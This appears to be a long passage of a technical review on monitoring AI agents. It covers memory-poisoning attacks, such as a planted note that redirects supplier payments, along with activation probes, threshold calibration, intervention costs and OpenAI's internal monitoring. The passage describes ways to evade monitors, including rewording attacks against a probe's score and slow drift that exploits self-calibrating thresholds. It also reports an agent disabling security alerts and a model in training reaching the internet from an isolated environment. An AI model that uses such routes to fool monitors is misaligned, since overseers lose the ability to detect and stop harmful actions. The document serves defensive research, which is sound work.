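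It also matters whether software enforces the label or only shows it to the model. *Hidden in Memory* tested a defence that marked each document as untrusted and reminded the model not to update memory from it alone. On the 500 preference and belief cases, this cut the rate of bad writes by GPT-5.5 from 99.8% to 4.6%, but the rate for GPT-5.4 was still 69.6%. Another defence, a longer instruction refined by an automated search, reduced the rate for Kimi-K2.6 to 6.2%, but an attack revised against that instruction raised it back to 64.6%. A rule in the payment tool that rejects unconfirmed accounts would not depend on the model following instructions.

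### Waiting until the agent uses the note

The harness could instead accept every note and check it when a later session loads it. The task is clear by then, so the harness can focus on the few notes that might affect a payment. But the email may no longer be available, and without a source label the note "Supplier is now paid into the new account ending 4471" looks like something the office manager said. The note also contains no instruction for an injection probe to detect.

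Retrieval may also leave no trace in the agent's log of tool calls. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied whether that log can expose memory poisoning attacks. If the agent has to fetch its memories with a tool, the log should show a retrieval before the harmful action, and it did in all 289 successful attacks that met Leong's conditions. But many frameworks put memories into the prompt automatically. In one comparison on GPT-4.1, the log showed the retrieval in all 80 successful attacks with a memory tool and in none of the 141 successful attacks without one. Leong regards this comparison as provisional because the successes came from few distinct scenarios.

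Even a complete log is weak evidence of an attack, because agents also consult their memory before doing legitimate work. In tests on 13 models, the pattern of retrieving a memory and then sending a message raised false alarms in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless cases. Leong calculates that if one case in a hundred is an attack, at most 3.85% of the alarms would be correct. Checking the recipient as well didn't solve the problem, since a rule based on the recipient alone flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses. Leong recommended the pattern as a first filter in an earlier version of his paper but has withdrawn that advice.

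Leong points out that this limit doesn't apply to monitors that read activations, because they don't rely on the tool log. But they might not work at retrieval time, when a probe would need to detect a false memory after the planted instruction had become an ordinary statement. This wasn't tested in the *Hidden in Memory* experiment, which read activations only while the poisoned document was still in the prompt.

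*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead checks which loaded memories would change what the agent does. In its example, an airline-booking agent loads five memories, including a harmless one that looks suspicious and a routine-looking one that supplies an attacker's payment address. Only removing the routine-looking one prevents the harm.

To find such memories, they start from a saved state just before the agent acts. They let the agent continue once with all its memories unchanged and once after a language model has rewritten a single memory to remove anything that looks harmful. They repeat the comparison several times and record whether the rewrite changed the action, removed the attack, removed a rule violation or restored the original task. Testing five memories takes five reruns per comparison, which is too slow for live use, so they do this in advance and train a faster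 model to predict the results from what is known before the action. In live use, this model flags a memory if any of the four predicted risks is above a threshold.

The payee note would be hard for this method to handle. The rewriting step is supposed to remove harmful instructions and keep harmless facts, but the harmful part of this note is the account number, which looks like a plain fact.

### Finding the bad memory after the damage

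Suppose no check catches the note, and a month later the supplier asks why it hasn't been paid. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, describe a way to find out which memory was responsible. For each memory $m_i$ that the agent loaded, they delete it, rerun the request and compare the harm:

$$\text{influence}(m_i) = h(\text{original run}) - h(\text{rerun without } m_i)$$

Here $h$ is 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Deleting the note with the false payee should send the payment to the right account, so that note scores $1 - 0 = 1$. Deleting the note with the office manager's preferred date format changes nothing, so that note scores 0.

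But suppose the assistant also saved a record of last month's payment to the false account. If either memory is enough to misdirect the money, deleting only one doesn't prevent the harm, so both score 0 for influence. Tan and colleagues therefore add a second score, which is high for memories that contradict others on the same subject. The final ranking weights influence at 60% and contradiction at 40%. Contradiction alone can't show which payee account is false, because the two accounts contradict each other equally.

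In a test of the method on GPT-4o, a malicious user planted records in the agent's memory by talking to it normally. Removing the top-ranked memories reduced attack success from 70% to zero on a question-answering task and from 83.3% to zero on a shopping task. Deleting the same number of memories at random on the question-answering task left attack success at 74%.

The result depends heavily on the weighting, so those zeros should be treated with caution. On the same question-answering task, attack success remained at 34% when influence had 40% of the weight, and at 29% when it had 80%. Repair also became less effective as false memories became more common. Attack success after repair rose from zero with 20% of the memories poisoned to 60% with 25% poisoned. Tan and colleagues suggest that the false memories begin to support each other at that point, and that restoring an older copy of the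 memory may then be the better remedy. Because false memories propagate, they are more likely to reach that point the longer an attack goes unnoticed.

The audit can't start until someone notices the harm, and it needs a log of which memories were loaded or a way to reconstruct one. It also has to find everything derived from the bad note, and Chen and colleagues report that evidence for repairing this derived material is still sparse. If the office manager deletes the false payee but leaves the record of last month's payment, the assistant may read that record next month and save the same account again.

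## When is a probe's score good enough to stop an action?

The thresholds for holding and refusing a call in the email example were illustrative. A designer choosing real ones has to know how many harmless tasks each threshold would interrupt and how many harmful actions it would catch. AUROC, the figure researchers report most often, doesn't give either number.

### Good ranking, useless alarm

Suppose a probe scores 100 safe tasks and 10 unsafe ones. Ninety-two of the safe tasks score below all the unsafe ones, and the other eight score above all of them. A random unsafe task then scores higher than a random safe one 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. If the office manager will accept false alarms on at most 5% of safe tasks, the threshold has to be above at least three of those eight, which also puts it above every unsafe task, so the monitor catches none of them. It can catch all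 ten if she will accept false alarms on 8%.

Gao studied a monitor that predicted whether an agent would carry out a planted instruction from AgentDojo. The monitor averaged Qwen2.5-7B's activations over the whole prompt just after the model had read the instruction. Its AUROC over individual attempts was 0.922. But at a threshold meant to keep false alarms at or below 5%, it caught none of the 38 attack scenarios in which the agent obeyed at least once.

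The two results are compatible because AUROC counts every pair of safe and unsafe cases equally, and most of those pairs involve safe cases with low scores. A probe's performance at a strict threshold depends almost entirely on the few safe cases with the highest scores, so it can do badly at that threshold without losing much AUROC.

### False alarms add up over a task

An agent usually passes several control points in one task, and each is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose each check on a safe task triggers the alarm with probability $p$, independently of the others. One check stays quiet with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ of them stay quiet with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

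$$P(\text{at least one false alarm}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

A 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes 22.6% over five checks, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. For a coding agent that makes 200 tool calls in one turn, even a 1% rate per check would interrupt 87% of safe turns.

The problem is worse when attacks are rare. Suppose the office manager's assistant and others like it handle 10,000 tasks, of which 10 are unsafe. The monitor catches 70% of the unsafe tasks, which is seven. It also has a false-alarm rate of 1% per check, so with ten checks per task it interrupts $1-0.99^{10}$, or 9.56%, of the 9,990 safe tasks, which is about 955.

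| Checks per task | Safe tasks interrupted | Unsafe tasks caught | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 7 | 14 |
| 2 | 199 | 7 | 28 |
| 10 | 955 | 7 | 136 |

This is the best argument for checking only before consequential calls and memory writes, but it depends on two assumptions. One is that the checks are independent, but in practice they are related because each prompt contains the whole previous prompt. If a harmless phrase in a supplier's email sets off the probe, it may do so again at every later check, so ten alarms may interrupt only one task. Gao shows that without independence, the task-level rate can be anywhere from $p$ to $np$ (or 100%, if $np$ is larger). In the ten-check example, that means between 100 and 999 interrupted tasks.

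The other assumption is that the monitor catches seven unsafe tasks regardless of how many checks it makes. Two well-placed checks might catch that many, but not if the harm comes through a call that the harness doesn't check.

A designer could also keep all ten checks and raise the threshold. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.2% per check would cut interruptions to about 199, the same as with two checks, but the higher threshold would probably miss some of the seven. Fewer checks are useful because they allow a lower threshold for the same number of interrupted tasks.

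A designer can avoid assuming that checks are independent by measuring whole tasks. The designer runs the agent on safe tasks, records the highest score from each one, and uses those scores to set the threshold. If 5% of them are above the threshold, 5% of these tasks would have triggered an alarm at some point, however closely the checks within a task are related.

### How many safe tasks it takes to set a threshold

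Choosing a threshold from recorded cases is called calibration, and the cases must be separate from those used to train the probe. With too few cases, the threshold may look safe by luck. Ten safe tasks without an alarm are weak evidence for a 5% false-alarm rate, since a monitor with a true rate of 20% would also raise no alarms on ten safe tasks about one time in nine.

Let $\alpha$ be the false-alarm budget, the largest share of safe tasks that the designer is willing to interrupt. Let $s$ be the score that exactly a share $\alpha$ of all safe tasks would exceed. Any threshold below $s$ would interrupt more safe tasks than the budget allows.

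The most cautious choice is to set the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent safe tasks, and to raise an alarm only above it. This threshold is below $s$ only if all $m$ tasks happened to score below $s$, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. The designer wants this probability to be at most some small number $\delta$:

$$(1-\alpha)^m \le \delta$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\log(1-\alpha)$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

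$$m \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

For a 5% budget at 95% confidence, both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are 0.05. The result is 58.4, so the designer needs at least 59 safe tasks. At the same confidence, the minimum is 29 tasks for a 10% budget and 299 for a 1% budget.

With 59 tasks, the threshold has to be the highest safe score, so a single unusual task can raise it above the scores of most attacks. More data allows a lower threshold at the same confidence. For a 5% budget, Gao could use the second-highest score with 100 safe cases and the twelfth-highest with 372.

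Some methods need less data because their guarantees are weaker. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares a threshold that stays within the budget with high confidence to one that stays within it on average, over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. By the paper's formula, the average guarantee needs only 19 safe cases for a 5% budget, but a designer who draws an unlucky set could still exceed the budget. The threshold with the average guarantee also caught more unsafe cases in the paper's experiments.

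When attacks are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate is too high. In the example with 10,000 tasks, if the office manager wants at least half of the alarms to be real, the monitor can interrupt only 7 of the 9,990 safe tasks, or 0.07%. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 4,300 safe tasks, but Gao's largest calibration set had 372.

### Gao's four tests

Gao applied these ideas to four sets of data. In each, he fixed the probe, set thresholds for budgets of 5% and 10% at 95% confidence, and then counted what happened on separate test cases. These are the results for monitors that use only activations:

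| Data | What the probe predicts | One case is | AUROC | 5% budget: false alarms / detected | 10% budget: false alarms / detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether an input is high-stakes | One input | 0.945 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
| LASR | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request | One request | 0.934 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
| AgentDojo, last token | Whether the agent will carry out a planted instruction | One attack scenario, tried up to ten times | 0.803 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
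| AgentDojo, average over the prompt | The same | The same | 0.922 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent's task will fail | One task template | 0.874 | No threshold possible | No threshold possible |

The two AgentDojo AUROCs aren't directly comparable, since the 0.922 covers individual attempts and the 0.803 covers whole scenarios. A scenario counts as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts triggers the alarm, and as detected if any of its unsafe attempts triggers it. Some scenarios had both safe and unsafe attempts, so they count towards both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate.

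Combining the activations with features of the text raised detection on Models Under Pressure to 64.2% at the 5% budget and 74.2% at the 10% budget. On LASR, the combination detected 71.9% and 78.2% at the same budgets. Gao had required in advance 80% detection at both budgets, and none of the monitors reached it. That threshold is his own, and a detection rate of 72% with few false alarms could still be useful when other controls back it up.

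The AgentDojo results also depend on what counts as one case. Gao recalculated them for the combined monitor, using one attempt per scenario and new thresholds. At the 10% budget, detection rose from 57.9% to 64.3%, and false alarms fell from 20.0% to 11.8%. Across the ten possible choices of attempt, detection at that budget ranged from zero to 95.7%. A harness that retries a failed task needs different thresholds from one that stops after the first attempt.

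### Why the thresholds disappointed

On ST-WebAgentBench, Gao had only 23 independent task templates to use as safe cases for calibration, but a 5% budget needs 59 and a 10% budget needs 29. His procedure therefore set the threshold at infinity, and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao rightly doesn't count the resulting lack of false alarms as a success. Reading the model more often within the same 23 templates wouldn't have helped, because repeated readings of related runs aren't independent evidence.

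LASR had plenty of data, and the main obstacle at the 5% budget was that safe and unsafe scores overlapped. When Gao dropped the confidence requirement and aimed for 5% on the calibration cases, detection rose only from 71.9% to 74.8%, so the requirement accounted for little of the shortfall. Separating the scores takes a better probe or another source of evidence, since more calibration data can't reduce the overlap.

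The designer can also train the probe for the false-alarm rates at which it will be used. In an exploratory test on LASR, Gao trained a monitor to rank cases well only at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-alarm budget it detected more (81.1%, up from 77.8%) with fewer false alarms (6.7%, down from 8.7%). Anyone choosing by AUROC would have picked the monitor that did worse at that budget. The method isn't reliable, though, because a version aimed at the 5% budget lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

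A monitor can raise more false alarms than expected when the cases in use differ from those used for calibration, as happened on AgentDojo. The last-token monitor's threshold was set on 100 safe cases for a 10% false-alarm budget, and Gao's calculation gave a false-alarm rate below 9% with 95% confidence. On the test cases, the rate was 18.7% (14 of 75), and the combined monitor's was 20.0%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been below 0.2%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The two sets contained different user tasks, as would happen if an assistant got a new kind of request.

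In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) also found that a threshold set for one agent can fail when the agent changes. Their monitor watches an agent operate a desktop computer and uses its behaviour, such as repeated actions and the number of tokens it writes, rather than its activations. In 200 random splits of their data, the false-alarm rate exceeded a 10% budget in 4.5% of cases, about the 5% expected at 95% confidence. When they replaced the agent's planning model with a stronger one and kept the old threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled.

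If a system continuously adjusts its threshold to keep the alarm rate on target, it can stop flagging a fault that is still present. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that when a fault permanently raises all scores by $\delta$ and the threshold changes in steps governed by a rate $\eta$, the monitor raises about $\delta/\eta$ extra alarms in total. It then returns to its usual alarm rate because the threshold has risen, even though the fault remains. With a rise of 0.2 and a rate of 0.01, that is about 20 extra alarms. A fault that develops slowly can pass while the alarm rate stays almost exactly on target. An attacker could exploit this by making his emails a little more suspicious each week, so a person should review each threshold change before it takes effect.

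An average can also hide a badly affected group. At the 5% budget, Gao's main AgentDojo monitors caught attacks only in the Slack application. His text-only monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% in Slack. If the office manager did most of her work in Slack, she could learn very little from the overall figure about how often the monitor would interrupt her.

Calibration on safe tasks limits how often the monitor interrupts them, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect any attacks. To estimate the detection rate, the designer also needs unsafe cases that resemble the attacks the monitor will face.

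### How far the audit goes

The four datasets are case studies chosen from a larger set of experiments, not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often activation monitors work. Gao doesn't claim that these monitors generally fail, and activations substantially improved detection at the 5% budget on Models Under Pressure and LASR.

The evidence on agents is narrow. Both agent tests read one layer of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The AgentDojo test used one kind of attack across four applications, and the ST-WebAgentBench test covered one web application. Before running the AgentDojo test, Gao set a minimum of 40 scenarios with an unsafe attempt, but he got 38. He labels the result as having insufficient support and didn't add scenarios to reach the minimum. The last-token monitor detected 2 of the 38 at the 5% budget, which is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere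 from about 1% to 18%.

The results on the other two datasets are retrospective, because Gao had already seen earlier results on them. Also, 207 of the 969 test requests in LASR appear in its training data. This overlap doesn't seem to explain the performance, because on the 762 new requests the activation monitor still detected 70.7% at the 5% budget, with false alarms on 1.8% of safe requests.

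### Whether the alarm comes early enough

A monitor can detect every failure but do so too late to prevent any of them. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with repetition loops, in which a model writes the same text over and over until it reaches its length limit. A rule that flags any response that reaches the limit has an almost perfect AUROC, but it flags the loop only after the model has finished writing.

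One study trained probes to raise an alarm before a model enters a loop, with thresholds set so that at most 5% of healthy calibration responses would trigger one. On Apertus-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the typical first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop, but on Mistral-7B it usually came after the loop had started. On Apertus, the AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer, yet the best layer flagged seven times as many of the last 256 tokens before the loop as the worst.

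A check at a control point avoids part of this problem, because the harness waits for the score before it runs the call. A monitor that needs several readings before it raises an alarm doesn't have that advantage. Kumar and colleagues add up evidence over a run with a method called CUSUM:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5)$$

The score $S_t$ measures how suspicious step $t$ looks, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total $W_t$ reaches a threshold. For a 10% budget, the threshold was 16.97. A step with $S_t = 2.5$ adds 2 to the total, so it would take nine such steps in a row to trigger an alarm. One odd step adds little to the total, which keeps false alarms down. At this budget, the monitor detected 42.3% of failed runs, typically 31 steps before they ended, and raised false alarms on 6.6% of successful runs.

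*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a different way of accumulating evidence. Its monitor combines simple rules, such as whether the agent repeated an action and the tool call then failed, and stops the run once the rules have fired often enough. On a set of programming tasks, it saved 34.5% of the tokens but stopped 13.6% of the runs that should have continued.

These methods suit an agent that gets stuck or drifts off course over many steps. They are too slow for the office manager's invoices, which the first bad call sends out. When one call can do the damage, the monitor has to rely on a single score, so the overlap between safe and unsafe scores is much harder to overcome. The harness could run both kinds of monitor, with a threshold on the single score for emails and payments and a running total for everything else. The designer would then have to calibrate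 them together, because an alarm from either one interrupts the task.

The warning also has to leave time for a useful response. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu et al., 2026) tested monitors that read an agent's recorded steps. On three of its four benchmarks, two of the older methods caught between 81% and 100% of failed runs, but only just before the runs ended. The paper's new method caught between 56% and 93% of failures on average across the four benchmarks, and its alarms came considerably earlier.

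### What the interruption does to the agent

Even an accurate, timely alarm can make an agent perform worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic that reads an agent's steps and predicts whether the task will fail, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning to the prompt.

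| Change in success rate, best of four versions | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (answering questions) | −2.3 points | 0.0 | −25.5 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | −4.4 | −4.4 | −30.0 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | +2.8 | +1.1 | +0.5 |

The explanation is that an interruption can break a task that was going well. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that would fail without the critic. Suppose interventions rescue a share $r$ of those tasks and ruin a share $d$ of the ones that would have succeeded. The change in the success rate is

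$$\Delta = p\,r-(1-p)\,d$$

which is positive only when $p > d/(r+d)$. In a pilot with 50 household tasks, Qwen-3-8B had a recovery rate of about 12% and a disruption rate of about 56%, so the agent had to fail on more than 82% of tasks for the critic to help. It failed on about 89%, and the critic did help. If an agent with the same two rates failed on half of its tasks, the critic would lower its success rate by 22 points.

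Better predictions wouldn't have changed the results much. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 57% of tasks by itself, 51% with the critic, and 49% when the system interrupted it at random, as often as the critic did. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that a perfect critic, intervening only on tasks that would otherwise fail, would gain between 4 and 8 points there. Nearly all of the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was often about to give the right answer but switched strategies instead.

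They recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the intervention, before deploying it. This is sensible, but a pilot that small gives rough estimates. At a success rate of 10.7%, each run of 50 tasks would include only about five successes in which to measure disruption. The experiments also tested only two simple kinds of intervention in one agent framework, and the failures were ordinary mistakes.

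A better response to the alarm can reverse the result. When Kumar and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, inspected the run and either gave the agent a short correction or made it plan again. This rescued 23 of 70 failed tasks. The monitor also flagged 46 tasks the agent had completed without help, and 8 of those failed when the researchers reran them with the correction switched on. By the formula above, this intervention rescues more tasks than it breaks if the agent fails on more than about 8% of its tasks, and this agent failed on 20%. The share of tasks it fully solved rose from 80.3% to 84.5%.

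The alarm was only partly responsible for the rescued tasks. Rerunning the failed tasks with Claude as the planner from the start also rescued 23, and Kumar and colleagues didn't test having Claude take over at random moments. The alarm still helped decide when to pay for the stronger model, which the system used on roughly a quarter of tasks. Stopping the agent at each alarm instead of handing over to Claude, with the threshold tuned to a 10% false-alarm rate, would have cut the share of solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%.

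*RESCUE* (2026), a paper on robots, argues that an imperfect monitor can be useful if it raises its alarm while an effective, easy response is still available. Even accurate monitoring can be worthless if the response comes too late or interrupts a run that would have succeeded.

Intervention is easier to justify for prompt injection than in these cases. The harness only has to refuse the call to stop the invoices from leaking, and the agent can still write the summary, whereas rescuing a failing task requires the agent to find a better way of doing it. Success rates on ordinary tasks also weight all failures equally, although sending a firm's invoices to a stranger is far worse than failing to summarise a thread.

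When attacks are rare, responding to alarms can disrupt many ordinary tasks for each attack prevented. Dong and colleagues tested a reminder inserted after an alarm. At the rates they measured on Qwen3.5-27B, a system that met one attack in every thousand tasks would lose about 78 ordinary tasks for each attack it prevented.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the example with ten checks per task, the monitor caught seven leaks and raised 955 false alarms. If each alarm only holds a call until the office manager approves it, and that takes her 30 seconds, the false alarms take about eight hours of her time over 10,000 tasks, which may be worth it to prevent seven leaks. If each alarm ends the task, she loses 955 pieces of work and would probably turn the monitor off. A score can therefore be good enough to justify holding a call but not refusing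 it. However, holding a call only prevents a leak if she reads the call before approving it, and she may stop doing so after a hundred harmless ones in a row.

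## What access to the model does this require, and who has it?

A threshold is only useful to someone who can get a score to compare with it. Many firms that build agents rent the model from another company, which returns text and keeps the activations on its own servers. A working check needs five things:

1. Activations from the chosen layer while the model runs live.
2. The exact input behind those activations, including any text the provider added to the prompt.
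3. Labelled runs of the same model, so that someone can fit the probe and set its threshold.
4. A connection from the inference server to the harness that delivers the score before the call runs.
5. Protection against anyone, including the agent, who might alter the score or switch the check off.

### Who can get what

The office manager's assistant could run under any of four arrangements, and the access differs a great deal between them.

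| | Developer running its own model | Operator hosting open weights | Customer of a host that runs probes | Customer of a closed API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live activations | Yes | Yes, after adding a capture step | Only the host has them | Only the provider has them |
| Exact input | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly, but the provider may add text |
| Labelled runs | Yes | Yes | The customer can label runs, and the host fits the probe | The customer can label runs but has no activations to fit a probe on |
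| Score before the call runs | Yes | Yes | If the host sends it with the call | Normally no |
| Protection from tampering | Its own job | Its own job | Shared with the host | No score to protect |

A developer that serves its own model can have all five if it also runs the tools. If a customer's harness runs the tools, the developer has the activations but can't stop a call that the harness has already received, so it has to withhold the call or pause the conversation before the text leaves its servers.

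An operator hosting open weights is in nearly as strong a position. Most of the probe experiments described so far used open models, so the operator could repeat them on its own tasks. It would have to add the capture step to its serving software and collect the labelled runs. Unlike a closed developer, it also faces attackers who can download the same model, train a similar probe on it and practise writing emails that score low.

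In the third arrangement, a hosting company runs the model and the probe, as the interpretability company Goodfire does with its hosted monitors, and the customer's harness controls what happens in response to the result.

A customer of a closed API can have the harness refuse the call to forward the invoices, but the API returns only text, not the model's activations. The customer could run a small open model on a copy of the same text and probe that model. This would be an external classifier, since it doesn't read the agent's own activations. It might detect the outsider's paragraph quite well, but it has less information for predicting whether the agent will follow the paragraph's instructions, because different models are vulnerable to different attacks.

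OpenAI gives some outside customers a limited signal. According to Diario TI, a version of OpenAI's monitoring covers tool use by models above the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity. It can pause a conversation, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own servers. It applies to only some kinds of API request. Customers receive alerts rather than scores, so they can't set a stricter threshold for payments than for calendar entries.

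### What a provider could return instead of activations

A provider could attach a probe's score to every tool call without revealing any activations. For the invoices, the harness might receive something like this:

```
{"score": 0.94,
 "probe": "follows-planted-instruction, version 3",
 "model_version": "(exact version)",
 "prompt_hash": "(fingerprint of the input)",
 "call_hash": "(fingerprint of the proposed call)",
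 "signature": "(provider's signature)"}
```

The harness could apply its own thresholds to this score as if it had run the probe itself. But the customer would have to trust the provider about things the customer can't see. The provider might have trained the probe to detect exposure and sold it as a predictor of obedience, in which case the harness would hold the assistant's calls even when the assistant had read a planted instruction and ignored it. The provider might also have fitted the probe on a different version of the model, or changed the probe since the customer last tested it.

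The customer can test some of this by running its own safe tasks and attacks, including attacks that the agent resists, and checking how the probe scores them. If the scores later drift, the customer can't tell whether the model, the probe or its own traffic has changed unless the provider reports the model and probe versions with every score.

Providers have a reason to return less detail, because someone who can submit text and read back a score to two decimal places can reword an attack until the score falls. A coarse answer, such as "allow" or "review", slows this search but also prevents customers from choosing their own threshold. Providers could compromise by giving precise scores only to verified customers, with a limit on repeated queries.

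A provider could also return something between a score and the raw activations. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by how far its activations lie from those of a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. They join the activations from every layer into one long vector $g$ and compute its angle to the vector of each anchor $a_i$:

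$$r_i(x)=\arccos\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}\right)$$

With 300 anchors, each input is represented by 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. Bakker and Louizos designed this to move probes between models, but a customer who received the angles could in principle also use them to train a probe on its own labels. On their safety tasks, probes on the angles did almost as well as ordinary probes on the same model (AUROC 0.949 against 0.965 on one dataset, 0.875 against 0.886 on the other). But 300 angles reveal much more about the input and the model than one score does.

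### Keeping the score honest on its way to the harness

A score that an attacker can change is worse than no score, because people will rely on it. If the server sent only the number, anything able to write to the connection could take the low score for "open the next message" and attach it to the call that forwards the invoices. The harness can prevent this by checking the two fingerprints in the message above against the prompt and the call it is about to run. It can also detect a forged or altered message by checking the signature, a cryptographic code that only the provider can produce, though a valid signature doesn't show that the probe is accurate.

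The agent itself could interfere with the check. A coding agent often has permission to edit files and change settings on the machine where its harness runs. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages also covered monitoring notifications. No attacker was involved, and the agent doesn't seem to have been trying to escape oversight. The check should therefore run under an account that the agent can't use, and the harness should hold any call that has no score.

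The score should also stay out of the prompt. If the harness includes a call's score of 0.94 in the prompt and the model retries with different wording, the loop becomes a search for a version that passes.

### What developers have disclosed about their own use

OpenAI has published the most detail about using probes on agents inside a company. On its own page, dated 29 October 2026, OpenAI says its four-layer system is meant to let responders intervene before an incident escalates. According to the forum post *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring*, the activation probes in the first layer inspect the model at every token it generates. This is much more often than checking only before tool calls would require.

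The probes cover less of OpenAI's work than the diagram suggests. NDTV Profit reports that frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the model that reviews text. Codex's coding agents are OpenAI's closest equivalent to the office manager's assistant, since they use tools on real work all day. NDTV Profit attributes the exemption to the "sensitivity of the probes", but it is unclear whether this means they flag too much of this traffic or too little.

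The monitoring is asynchronous, according to Diario TI, so the agent keeps working without waiting for the monitors to score each call. When a model in training reached the internet from an isolated environment in September, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. For now, false alarms limit when the company will page its staff, and for some traffic it doesn't page them at all.

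OpenAI also leaves a training example's reward unchanged when the example sets off a monitor. Its earlier work found that a model that loses reward for revealing misconduct in its written reasoning may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping. The same caution makes sense for anyone running a probe, because a model trained to get low probe scores may learn to change its activations while behaving just as badly.

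Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that 75% to 94% of what internal agents did when running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model was within the monitoring system's scope. They also found ways an agent could in principle have avoided the system. According to Diario TI, OpenAI says it has fixed most of the vulnerabilities and is still working on one fix. METR's notice originally said all of them were fixed, and METR corrected it on 29 October. The reviewers haven't verified the fixes. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher, and that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a summary that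 the company had the right to redact.

The reviewers assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI has expanded it a good deal since. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools. The reported findings concern how much traffic the monitors covered and whether an agent could evade them. They provide little information about the probes' accuracy, and OpenAI's October account gives no detection rates. OpenAI's use of probes is therefore mainly evidence that a large developer finds them affordable and worth trying.

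Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed probes against misuse by users, but they describe monitoring their own agents mainly with models that read text. According to a comparison by Diario TI (2026), Anthropic's automated monitors review transcripts of internal use after the event. A DeepMind prototype reviewed about a million coding tasks in a similar way and led to a live monitor for Gemini Spark, one of DeepMind's agents. Diario TI also cites METR's finding that, in an incident with Anthropic's Mythos 5, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. The reasoning presumably made the actions sound justified. A probe could provide a useful second signal in such a case, although it could also be misled if it reads the model after the model has written the same reasoning.

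### A probe belongs to one version of a model

The weights $w$ assign a meaning to each number in the activation vector, and an update to the model can change what those numbers mean. In the three-number example from earlier, the vector before the assistant forwards the invoices was $(1.5, -0.4, 0.8)$, and the probe scored it 0.94. Suppose a round of fine-tuning (further training on new examples) rotates every vector a quarter turn in its first two numbers, so that $(a, b, c)$ becomes $(-b, a, c)$. The vector is now $(0.4, 1.5, 0.8)$, and

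$$w\cdot h+b = 0.8-1.5+0.4-1=-1.3$$

for a score of 0.21. The harness runs the call. No information has disappeared from the activations, and nothing produces an error message, but the probe is reading them in the wrong coordinates.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested whether the unchanged probes still worked after the models were updated. The updates were of two kinds, quantisation and fine-tuning. Quantisation stores the model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory to run. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training only a small add-on, called an adapter, and QLoRA does the same on top of a quantised model. Duan made 2,520 comparisons by varying the update, the layer, the training sample and what the probe detects.

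| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, standard 8-bit and 4-bit | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights only | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, adapter merged into the model | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
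| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Fine-tuning often damaged the probes, while quantisation did almost no damage. The damage depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all updates, probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of comparisons. Probes that distinguished unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound unsafe lost that much in 8%, even though one of the adapters had retrained the models' safety behaviour.

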